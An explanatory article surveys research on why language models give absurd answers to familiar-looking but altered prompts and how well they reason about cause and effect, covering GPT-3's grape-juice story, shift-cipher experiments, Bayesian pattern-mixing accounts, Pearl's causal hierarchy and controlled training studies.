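# Why language models fail on unfamiliar scenarios and misjudge cause and effect

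## What the failure looks like and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The same model can answer a hard question well and an easy one absurdly. Often the easy question resembles something common in the text the model learned from but differs in one fact that matters. Sometimes that text contained nothing like it. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from a poor grasp of cause and effect, how much comes from reliance on familiar wording, and how much newer models have improved.

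### GPT-3 and the grape juice

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, a model OpenAI had announced that May, on a set of short prompts. (A prompt is the text a user gives a model to continue or answer.) OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. In one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it, and the next sentence is "You are now dead." But Marcus and Davis (2020) pointed out in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that many recipes online mix the two juices and that one company sells the blend.

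Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 runs, most of them in pairs at two settings of the "temperature", a number that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. At temperature 0, the program always takes the continuation it rates most probable. The drinker then ended up in hospital when the drink contained a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died when it contained the grape juice. Marcus and Davis marked the first three as successes, but all four stories ended in harm, and the one harmless addition had the worst outcome. At temperature 0.7, where chance plays a part, the drink with bleach in it "tastes OK". The correct answer about bleach is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on the bleach.

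Marcus and Davis attributed the death in GPT-3's continuation to phrasing, since words like "You are now dead" often follow sentences in which someone cannot smell a drink, is thirsty and swallows it. That explanation fits the four drinks, though they gave no count of such passages in GPT-3's training text. They had first tried the prompts on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those that it continued sensibly. They called their tally (71 successes, 70 failures, 16 flawed) "essentially meaningless". The collection shows that this kind of error happens, but not how often.

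Current models handle this case. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, ran six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3, which had the drinker take a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste. Because Alexander picked only failures, his test could show improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set as 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, or 50 per cent, up from 45 per cent two years earlier. GPT-3 no longer treated the juice as deadly, but its answer to a sum about frogs on a log, six minus two plus three, had gone from a correct seven to a wrong five. In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus prompts that Alexander had collected.

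By then the prompts had been on the web for years, so the model may have relied on memorization, which means reproducing a text or solution seen in training instead of working the answer out from the question. One reader of the GPT-4 post suspected that OpenAI had put the examples into the training data. Another replied that the published articles contain only GPT-3's bad continuations, so training on them should not help much. A third had reworded a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. None of this is a controlled test, and memorization remains a concern. In April 2026 TechRadar reported, in *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…*, that ChatGPT now counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still had trouble with "cranberry".

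### How a model learns to produce text

Developers begin by collecting text: for GPT-3, according to MIT Technology Review (2021), thousands of books and most of the internet. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, so that the real one would have received a higher probability. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ it tries to make the following sum small:

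L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If the probability was one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so a correct statement and a popular mistake score the same if they are equally likely to come next.

Predicting text is also a different skill from answering well. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token of web text than even a small model of roughly GPT-1's quality. A model can therefore beat people at predicting text and still write nonsense about juice. Prediction may still teach more than surface habits. Gwern (2020), a writer who tested GPT-3 at length that summer, argued that sufficiently varied text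 is too much to memorize, so a large enough network predicts best by learning abstractions. The later experiments are largely attempts to measure how far real models do this.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. The GPT-3 of 2020 had no post-training and only continued the text it received. Alexander noted that nobody had told GPT-3 it was taking a reasoning test. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the newer version continued with "Spanish", which he found sensible because Americans rarely announce that they are fluent in English. One could similarly defend the juice drinker's death, since a story that dwells on a drink you cannot smell is usually leading up to something.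 This defence is much weaker for a post-trained model that answers a plain question wrongly.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Users of older models got a similar effect by asking for the steps, a method known as chain of thought. The model predicts the rest of the text partly from these steps, so a line such as "grape juice is a drink" can change the ending.

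### What "similar to the training data" can mean

The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks a model learned from, and how often each appeared. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike anything common in that range, in content, structure or both. "Unlike" is ambiguous here because an input can differ in wording, topic or causal structure, and these three kinds of difference are easy to confuse.

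Someone might ask, "My phone fell into the full bath. Should I wait a day before I switch it on?" The usual advice is to wait, because current running through wet circuits can ruin them. Changing "full" to "empty" leaves the wording and topic almost the same, but now there is no water, so there is nothing to dry. The question "The hedge trimmer stood out in last night's storm. Can I plug it in this morning?" shares few words with the full-bath question and concerns a garden tool, but the mechanism is the same. "What did the first waterproof phone cost?" shares only its topic with the full-bath question.

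The two bath questions form a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one small fact which reverses the right answer. People who write about phones in baths nearly always mean baths full of water, so in ordinary text "phone", "bath" and "switch it on" go together with "wait". This is a spurious correlation, a regularity that held in the training data but does not determine the right answer, so relying on it fails when circumstances change. A model that relied on it would recommend a day's wait for the empty bath. Selectivity measures how much a model's choice changes when the fact that should decide it is removed. GPT-3's selectivity on the question of harm or no harm was zero across the four drinks at temperature 0.

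A reader could reason from the bath to the hedge trimmer using a causal model, which represents what causes what and can be used to predict what happens when something is changed. An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable from outside, as opposed to merely observing its value. For example, a phone lying in a bowl of rice has probably been wet, since many people try to dry phones that way, but putting a dry phone into rice does not make it wet. Text records many observations like that of the phone in rice, and someone who has learned only which things occur together may wrongly predict the effect of putting it there.

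### Four sources of a wrong answer

A model may fail because it lacks a fact. GPT-3, for example, could not have learned about grape juice if its training text had never mentioned it. The sign of a missing fact is an error that persists through every direct way of asking for the fact and disappears once the prompt supplies it. A single failed prompt proves little, because another prompt might bring the knowledge out. As Gwern put it, sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Marcus and Davis themselves reported that GPT-3 chose "safe" when a multiple-choice prompt asked whether the juice mixture was dangerous or safe. They reported only one run, and a random guess would have been right half the time, but the result still counts against a plain gap in knowledge.

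In other cases the fact is available to the model, but a familiar pattern overrides it. The model then answers correctly when asked for the fact alone, answers incorrectly when the familiar wording surrounds it, and gives the same answer even when the deciding fact changes. The juice story shows some of each of these signs, so this is the most likely explanation for that failure.

A wrong belief about what causes what produces a different pattern of errors. "Belief" here means a regularity in a model's answers and implies nothing about an inner life. The error should persist when the question is reworded and spread to related questions in the direction that the wrong causal model predicts. GPT-3's responses to another prompt, in which rain has soaked a sack of flour that you need for baking, may be an example. At both temperature settings, GPT-3 continued the story by drying the flour, once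 on a table with a fan and once on a tarp in the sun, although, as Marcus and Davis remarked, soaked flour has to be thrown out. If GPT-3 treated soaking as reversible, it should also try to save a wet bag of cement. Marcus and Davis used only one wording, so it remains unclear whether a wrong causal belief produced the error.

The last source is a random glitch, an error that comes from sampling chance or a technical fault and does not recur in the same form when the question is asked again. In another story from the same collection, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At temperature 0.7, the model's continuation turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which is acceptable. Chance cannot explain the juice error, because "You are now dead" appeared at temperature 0 and again after Marcus and Davis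 corrected a missing word in the prompt. The repeat is informative because the prompt had changed, whereas an identical prompt at temperature 0 returns identical text. A failure is systematic when the same wrong answer, or the same kind of wrong answer, recurs across repeated runs and rewordings. If a model's answers vary from run to run, it takes many samples to distinguish a systematic failure from a random glitch.

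These sources of failure can combine, and the combination can change as models improve. In the 2022 rerun by Davis and Marcus, the drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, the grape juice was "probably" fine, and the suntan lotion had no effect except perhaps on someone with an allergy. The outcome now depended on what was in the glass. The remaining mistake, about the lotion, looks more like a missing fact or a wrong causal belief than a tendency to continue a familiar poisoning story.

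### Where these errors sit among known failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research on such errors and sorts it by kind of reasoning and kind of failure. It defines a reasoning failure as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. The reasoning can be informal (everyday judgement), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (about physical things and actions). Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across domains. Application-specific failures belong to a particular domain. Robustness failures occur when a model changes its answer because of a small change to the question that should make no difference.

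This scheme places the misapplied pattern under informal reasoning, as weak inhibitory control, which is psychologists' term for difficulty in suppressing a habitual response when the context calls for another. Song and colleagues class it as fundamental. They list next-token training among the causes proposed in the literature, since it favours completing a statistical pattern over deliberate reasoning. Errors about cause and effect are split between categories, with causal inference under formal logic and ignorance of how objects behave under embodied reasoning. The proposed cause of that ignorance is that models learn from text and never handle anything. Neither axis records whether an error recurs, so the scheme does not separate systematic failures from glitches.

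The survey reports mixed results for remedies. Writing out steps helps models combine several facts and rely less on shallow matching, but models built for reasoning still miscount letters and objects. RLHF can amplify biases because the human raters are biased too. Song and colleagues published the survey in January 2026, but much of the work they cite tested models from GPT-3 to o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. "Fundamental" is best read as a judgement about those models, and results from newer models may overturn it.

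Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has proposed a standard for overcoming such failures. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says the core of understanding is being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation". She says people do this using concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations and events that let them infer causes and predict the results of actions they have never tried. Her example is a letter puzzle that asks what ijkl becomes if abcd becomes abce. People and language models both answer ijkm. When she and Martha Lewis posed such puzzles in an alphabet with some letters out of order, people still did well, but the GPT models they tested did worse.

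Her standard also clarifies the disagreement between Gwern and Marcus. Gwern holds that one good prompt is enough to show that the model has the knowledge, while Marcus and Davis object that nobody can tell beforehand which wording will bring it out. Both can be right about GPT-3, but the second point matters more to anyone who has to rely on an answer.

### Kinds of evidence

According to Song and colleagues, research on these failures usually starts with a simple prompt that a model gets badly wrong, then moves on to larger tests. Collecting many wrong answers is not enough to find the cause, and each method can explain only part of the failure.

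Mathematical theory can show when a text predictor should favour the familiar continuation, provided that the theory's assumptions hold for real models. Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what data it was trained on, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model, but the models researchers train for this purpose are usually small. Changing the deciding fact in a famous puzzle while keeping the wording isolates the effect of the wording. Everyday questions with an unstated requirement, like the car-wash question of 2026, test whether a model uses a fact that the prompt leaves out. Tests of causal reasoning can separate the ability to identify what occurs together from the ability to predict the effect of an intervention, as long as the model cannot recall the textbook example. Newly built tasks limit memorization while they are still new.

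Studies in medicine and reports from everyday use show whether the problem matters outside the laboratory, but researchers usually have less control over its cause in these settings. Repeated sampling can establish that an error is systematic, but it doesn't show which of the other three sources produced the error.

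## Theory: why text prediction can favour a familiar pattern over the actual situation

Theory offers two explanations for why a language model might give an answer that fits the usual situation instead of the one in the prompt. The first is that a model trained to predict text tends to favour whatever is common in text, even when the prompt fully determines the correct answer. The second is that data on which things occur together generally doesn't show what causes what. Either could lead to the same absurd answer, but they differ on when the error should appear and how to fix it.

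### A preference for likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected that training language models to predict the next word (autoregression) would affect their accuracy even when people use them for other tasks, such as sums and puzzles. Accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is.

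Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. The most probable output for a given input is the one that makes this product largest:

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well an output fits the input, while P(output) is how common the output is in text generally. Suppose a model has to decode a word, and the correct result is "owl" in a place where people nearly always write "own". If the model had learned the code perfectly, "own" would have a fit of zero, so it would not matter how common the word is. If it has learned the code only roughly, it may rate "owl" as, for illustration, a ten times better fit. But if "own" is a hundred times more common in that place, multiplying fit by commonness gives "own" a score ten times higher. Probability can therefore affect even a task that has exactly one right answer. McCoy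 and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that does this calculation, not that the model actually does it.

### The cipher experiments

The main test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". All 25 possible shifts use the same procedure, but some are far more common online than others. Forum users hide puzzle solutions with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. Tutorial writers often demonstrate a shift of one, or the shift of three that Julius Caesar used. In C4, a large collection of web text, rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of two.

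McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 news sentences with each shift and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them, using a prompt that named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76 per cent at 3 and at least half at 13. It decoded under 3 per cent at every other shift, including 2 per cent at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 per cent at 13 and none at the other shifts. Difficulty does not explain these scores, because anyone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2. Frequency doesn't explain them completely either, since rot-13 was the most common shift in C4 but not GPT-4's best. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents from C4.

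Accuracy depended on the sentence as well as the cipher. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of scrambled strings of unlikely words. The researchers also changed one word in each ordinary sentence, for example replacing "own" with "owl" at the end of a question about people building a bridge of their own. Both models gave the usual word more often than the correct one. With rot-10, a rare shift, GPT-4's answers often had little to do with the input and turned into well-known sayings, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

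These errors have different sources. GPT-4 could often decode rot-13, so when it wrote "own" for "owl", a familiar pattern seems to have overridden that skill. It seems to have been unable to decode rot-10, so it produced familiar text instead. Bayes' rule applies to both cases, because the less reliably a model can decode the cipher, the more its answer depends on how common the output is in general.

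Overall word frequency cannot explain some errors. When GPT-4 decoded rot-2 text, it sometimes wrote words about codes, such as "decryption" where the answer was "decision", even though "decision" is much more common. The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, which made related words more likely. The words the model favours therefore depend on the surrounding wording, including wording that should not affect the answer.

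GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 per cent accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3 per cent. It got 33 per cent of its answers right when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Sorting provides the best control for difficulty. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on alphabetical sorting and 32 per cent on the reverse. Writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. If sorting backwards were hard in itself, GPT-4 should also have done much worse at putting numbers in descending order.

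McCoy and colleagues claim that rare cases are harder for these models, not that models cannot solve them. Their prompts did not ask for intermediate steps, and they estimated frequencies from public text collections that may differ from the models' training text. A peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

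### Reasoning models and later tests

The effect partly persisted in a model trained to reason in steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with a reasoning mode. Its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. But it had improved so much on rare tasks that it scored about the same on them as on the common versions.

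But near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the encoded sentences were less likely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9 per cent against 100 per cent).

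McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect such a model. The model also produces its reasoning steps by predicting text, so the same preference for probable text can affect those steps. If the model in effect weighs several lines of reasoning, it may also favour one that ends in a likely-looking answer.

Later work largely agrees, though some of it comes from the same researchers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy extended the cipher test to models that write out their steps. They chose ciphers because a shift can be rare without being complicated, which let them separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), they found that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did well at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse at the others. *Strategy-Induct* itself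 tested a way to generate better task instructions. These helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they included what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. This suggests that models struggled with rare shifts partly because they lacked a procedure, which a prompt can supply.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also used shift ciphers, and at a shift of 12 GPT-4o got at most 36 per cent of its answers exactly right. At a shift of three, GPT-4o described the procedure correctly in one case but decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", a meaningless string that the model replaced with a similar English word. A single example proves little, but the probability account predicts this kind of error.

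The effect should also depend on model size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into training text at controlled frequencies, and larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. A task that is too rare for one model may therefore be common enough for a larger successor to learn. The blog Invent with Python (April 2026) reported that chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek decoded a short message and addressed the writer by the name hidden in it, but the message was in rot-13, a common cipher, so the result is not evidence about rare ones. Most of the models in the other tests date from 2023 to early 2025, so their results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

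### A riddle with one word changed

The same reasoning applies to everyday questions. A prompt can often be read as an instance of several familiar patterns, such as a well-known riddle, a recipe or a request for directions. Let t stand for such a pattern. The probability of an answer is then a mixture over the patterns:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(t | prompt) × P(answer | t, prompt)

P(t | prompt) is the weight of pattern t given the whole prompt, and P(answer | t, prompt) is the probability of the answer if that pattern applies.

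Take a famous riddle and change one word so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Suppose that, judging by the rest of the wording, the probability is 0.999 that the text is the famous riddle and 0.001 that it is a new question. The altered word is unusual in the famous riddle but not impossible, since people misquote riddles, so give it a probability of 0.02 there. In a new question give it 0.5. The weights are now in this proportion:

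famous riddle: 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998

new question: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The famous riddle still has 0.01998 / 0.02048 of the probability, or about 97.6 per cent. The altered word favoured the new question by 25 to 1, but the famous riddle started out ahead by 999 to 1. If the famous riddle always leads to the famous answer and the new question never does, a model at temperature 0 gives the wrong answer every time. A model that samples from these probabilities answers correctly about once in 41 attempts.

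If most texts that nearly match the riddle are careless copies of it, the famous answer is the most likely continuation, and a text predictor that gives it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The answer is wrong as a reply because the person asking meant the riddle as they wrote it.

The result is very sensitive to the numbers. A second clue of the same strength, if it were independent of the altered word, would cut the weight of the famous riddle to about 62 per cent, and a third would cut it to 6 per cent. If people misquoted the riddle so rarely that the altered word had a probability of 0.0001 in it, that word alone would cut the weight to about 17 per cent. A small change to a prompt can therefore reverse the answer, and a model that improves slightly may appear to overcome the problem suddenly. Intermediate steps do not help if they retell the riddle in its usual form, because the retelling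 adds evidence for the famous version.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that gives some support to this picture. The researchers asked GPT-3, Luminous and OPT whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, and all three models chose the metal. The researchers then put that answer into the prompt as what most people say, and ended with the words "but in reality". GPT-3 now completed the text by saying that they weigh the same. The new wording hinted that the metal was the wrong choice, but it gave no information about weight, and GPT-3 could have followed the hint by choosing the feathers. It seems that GPT-3 could already produce the right answer, and the hint made the pattern leading to it more likely.

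*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises a similar idea. It assigns a probability to each pair of a "key" and a task based on how often the two occur together in the training text. A "shortcut key" belongs to a pair that is more frequent than the correct pair, even though the decisive detail in the prompt points to the correct one. Such counts could make the theory testable if they closely approximate the probabilities a model has learned.

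The mixture formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any set of patterns that covers all the cases without overlap, whatever happens inside the model. It is therefore not evidence in itself. Researchers can use it to learn about real models only by estimating the weights or changing them on purpose, as in the experiments with altered riddles. Post-training can also change the weights, for example if it rewards close attention to what a user has written.

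### What observation leaves open

Giving more weight to the right reading would not help a model that represents cause and effect incorrectly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. At the level of association, you ask what you can infer from one observation about another. For example, if people are carrying umbrellas, how likely is it that the streets are wet? At the level of intervention, you ask what an action would do. If somebody handed everyone an umbrella, how likely would wet streets be? At the level of counterfactuals, you ask how a past event would have gone if something had been different. The streets are wet today, but would they be wet if it had not rained?

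Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that people carry umbrellas and streets are wet exactly when it rains. Umbrellas are then a perfect sign of wet streets, so P(wet | umbrella) = 1. To find the effect of handing out umbrellas, you remove the influence of rain on who carries one and leave the rest alone:

P(wet | do(umbrella)) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) + P(no rain) × P(wet | no rain) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

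The streets are wet as often as they were before, because umbrellas have no effect on them.

This calculation relied on knowing that rain causes umbrellas. Suppose instead that umbrellas caused rain. People would carry umbrellas on half of all days, for no reason, and the umbrellas would bring on rain, which would wet the streets. A record of this world would look the same, with umbrellas, rain and wet streets together on half the days and none of them on the rest, but here P(wet | do(umbrella)) = 1. A longer record would not help you tell the two worlds apart. You would need an experiment or outside knowledge about umbrellas.

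The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and others proved, generalises this point. Zečević and colleagues write that observational data alone "can not be used to uniquely determine causal statements" without added causal assumptions.

Experiments cannot always answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure the patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop the others from recovering. The trial would have the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

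Predicting which words follow others is a form of association. If all a model has learned about umbrellas is that they go with wet streets, it will predict wet streets even when a shop gives umbrellas away on a sunny morning.

### What good decisions under change require

Perhaps a system could cope with changed circumstances without knowing any causes, by means of good enough rules of thumb. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that this cannot work if the changes are varied enough. Their theorem is about an agent that makes some observations, takes one decision and receives a utility U, a number for how well things went. The agent's regret δ is the expected utility that it loses by not following the best policy:

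δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

A distribution shift is a change in the conditions in which the agent makes decisions. The theorem uses shifts caused by interventions on the environment, including interventions that change a variable's value by a rule instead of fixing it, and random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain.

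If the agent's regret stays below δ for every such shift, one can work out from its decisions alone an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that influences the utility. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. If the regret is zero, the model is exact. Richens and Everitt also proved that, conversely, a nearly correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

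For example, suppose an agent sees whether people carry umbrellas and chooses between boots and shoes, scoring 1 if the choice suits the street and 0 if it doesn't. In normal conditions, the rule "if there are umbrellas, wear boots" always scores 1. Now somebody hands everyone an umbrella and, with probability 0.8, also stops any rain. The probability of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The rule still chooses boots and scores 0.1 on average, while shoes would score 0.9, so its regret (the gap between the two) is 0.8. To do better, the agent has to act as though rain causes people to carry umbrellas and the umbrellas don't affect the street. The proof shows that you can recover the causal links and their probabilities by varying the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's best choice switches.

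Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor's old rules for judging risk from symptoms may no longer hold, and the doctor cannot try out random decisions. To keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Medical software would need the same knowledge to do as well.

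The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends, just as choosing boots does not make the street wet. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The agent must also cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because in some finely balanced ones, certain causes never affect the average outcome. The theorem does not cover some kinds of change, such as adding new variables.

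A chatbot that gives advice does not fit the assumption about decisions well, because its advice can change what the user does and therefore what happens. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved that it does. Here, "having learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, whatever form that information takes inside the agent.

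The theorem supports only limited conclusions about an agent that fails. An agent without even an approximate causal model must have high regret under at least one of the shifts, but the theorem doesn't identify which one, so the agent could pass every test that anyone happens to run. A bad decision also doesn't prove that the agent has no causal knowledge. It may know enough and fail to use it, as when a familiar pattern overrides an available fact. A serious mistake does show that the agent doesn't have low regret under every shift, so the theorem no longer guarantees that it has the full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned some of the causal relations.

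### Causal knowledge from text

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever that property is. If text counts as observed data, no amount of text, it seems, could teach a language model about interventions.

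Zečević and colleagues describe what they call a loophole in this argument. Measurements of altitude and temperature show that higher places tend to be colder. But an encyclopedia can state outright that going higher lowers the temperature, and a language model can learn that statement like any other sequence of words. Formally, they call one causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first answers questions about interventions in the second. Here, the first model is the process by which people write about the weather and umbrellas, and the second is the weather and umbrellas themselves. Someone who reads that umbrellas do not affect whether the street is wet can conclude, without running an experiment, that P(wet | do(umbrella)) equals P(wet), which is 0.5.

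They therefore conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly if and only if the correct answer is the one that minimises its training error. In their reading, the causal fact must have occurred in the training data and must have been the best continuation of the question. The model would then be a "causal parrot" that repeats causal facts from its training text, along with any causal errors the text contains. This would explain why models answer some causal questions well and others badly.

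Zečević and colleagues did not prove the conjecture. Proving it would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text and showing that those facts were the best answers by the measure used in training. They consider this infeasible, or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only how often models answer causal questions correctly.

The mixed results fit the conjecture but also fit other explanations, and one result is hard to reconcile with it. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". No text could have stated those causal facts in advance. GPT-4 may have learned from text the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But if applying a general rule to new things counts as reciting, it is hard to say what would count as causal reasoning.

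Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version of the parrots argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, pointing out that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental results are still evidence about interventions when someone reads about them afterwards. Scientific articles describe what researchers changed and what happened next, and so do programmers' accounts of debugging. Such text records an intervention, do(X), together with its result, so a model that predicts it well is predicting the effects of interventions.

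Both sides agree that text contains causal information, but they disagree about whether a model can go beyond the causal facts it has read. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a network that learned only by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then made the change that would raise a target variable the most. The network learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training.

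In the training episodes, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to do its own experiments. It still came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlation. The network could not have memorised the link from D to E during training, so it had learned a way of finding causes and applied it to a new case.

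The same researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. In a text game, either colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which feature it was. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could identify the third when that feature decided the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that gave the best performance on the two features they covered, so an ordinary user with a less carefully chosen prompt might not see the same behaviour.

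Lampinen and colleagues tested only small causal systems, and they expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that learn only from text. Their network also had to experiment during the test, because observation alone was not enough. For a model that can run code or use other tools to try something and see what happens, the results are strong evidence against the parrots argument. But a chatbot asked a single question usually cannot experiment and has to answer from what it has read and what the prompt contains. Success at experimenting does not show that it can predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has described.

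## Experiments with models whose training data is known

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a question was new to a commercial model, so the model's successes and failures are both hard to interpret. Researchers who train a model from scratch know what its training data contains because they choose it. They can include every part of a problem many times and never include the whole problem. This rules out memorization as the explanation if the model solves the problem, and missing facts as the explanation if it fails.

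In an early example, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on lists of inputs and outputs of a hidden mathematical function. Earlier work had shown that such a network can handle a new function from a familiar family after seeing a few examples of it. Yadlowsky and colleagues included several families in the training data, so the network also had to work out which family each function came from. They called this ability "narrow". Later experiments measured more closely how performance changes as tests move away from the training data.

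### Letter strings at a known distance from training

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built problems from strings of letters and two operations. The first, here called "rotate", is the rot-13 cipher, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem gives a string and names two operations to carry out in order. The training examples also include the intermediate step, so an example for "rotate, then shift" contains APPL, then NCCY, then the answer CCYN.

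The researchers then tested combinations of operations that were missing from the training data:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Step and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning. Those models' training data contained no shifts, so they had no way to learn what the word for one meant, and a person would have failed too. The second row is more important because that model was trained on both operations, in both positions, and still almost never succeeded at shifting twice.

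The models' outputs suggest that they completed the familiar routine instead of following the instruction. One model, trained only on "rotate, then shift", had to rotate HUSP twice, which gives UHFC and then HUSP again. It wrote UHFC correctly, but then named shift as the next operation and answered HFCU. Across the test in the second row, the intermediate string was right every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong.

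In another output, the answer does not follow from the step. A model trained on four-letter strings had to rotate and then shift IGLLQ. The correct step is VTYYD and the correct answer is TYYDV, but the model wrote TYY as its step and TYYV as its answer. The step contains no V, so the answer cannot have come from the step alone, and the written reasoning was not a full record of how the model reached its answer.

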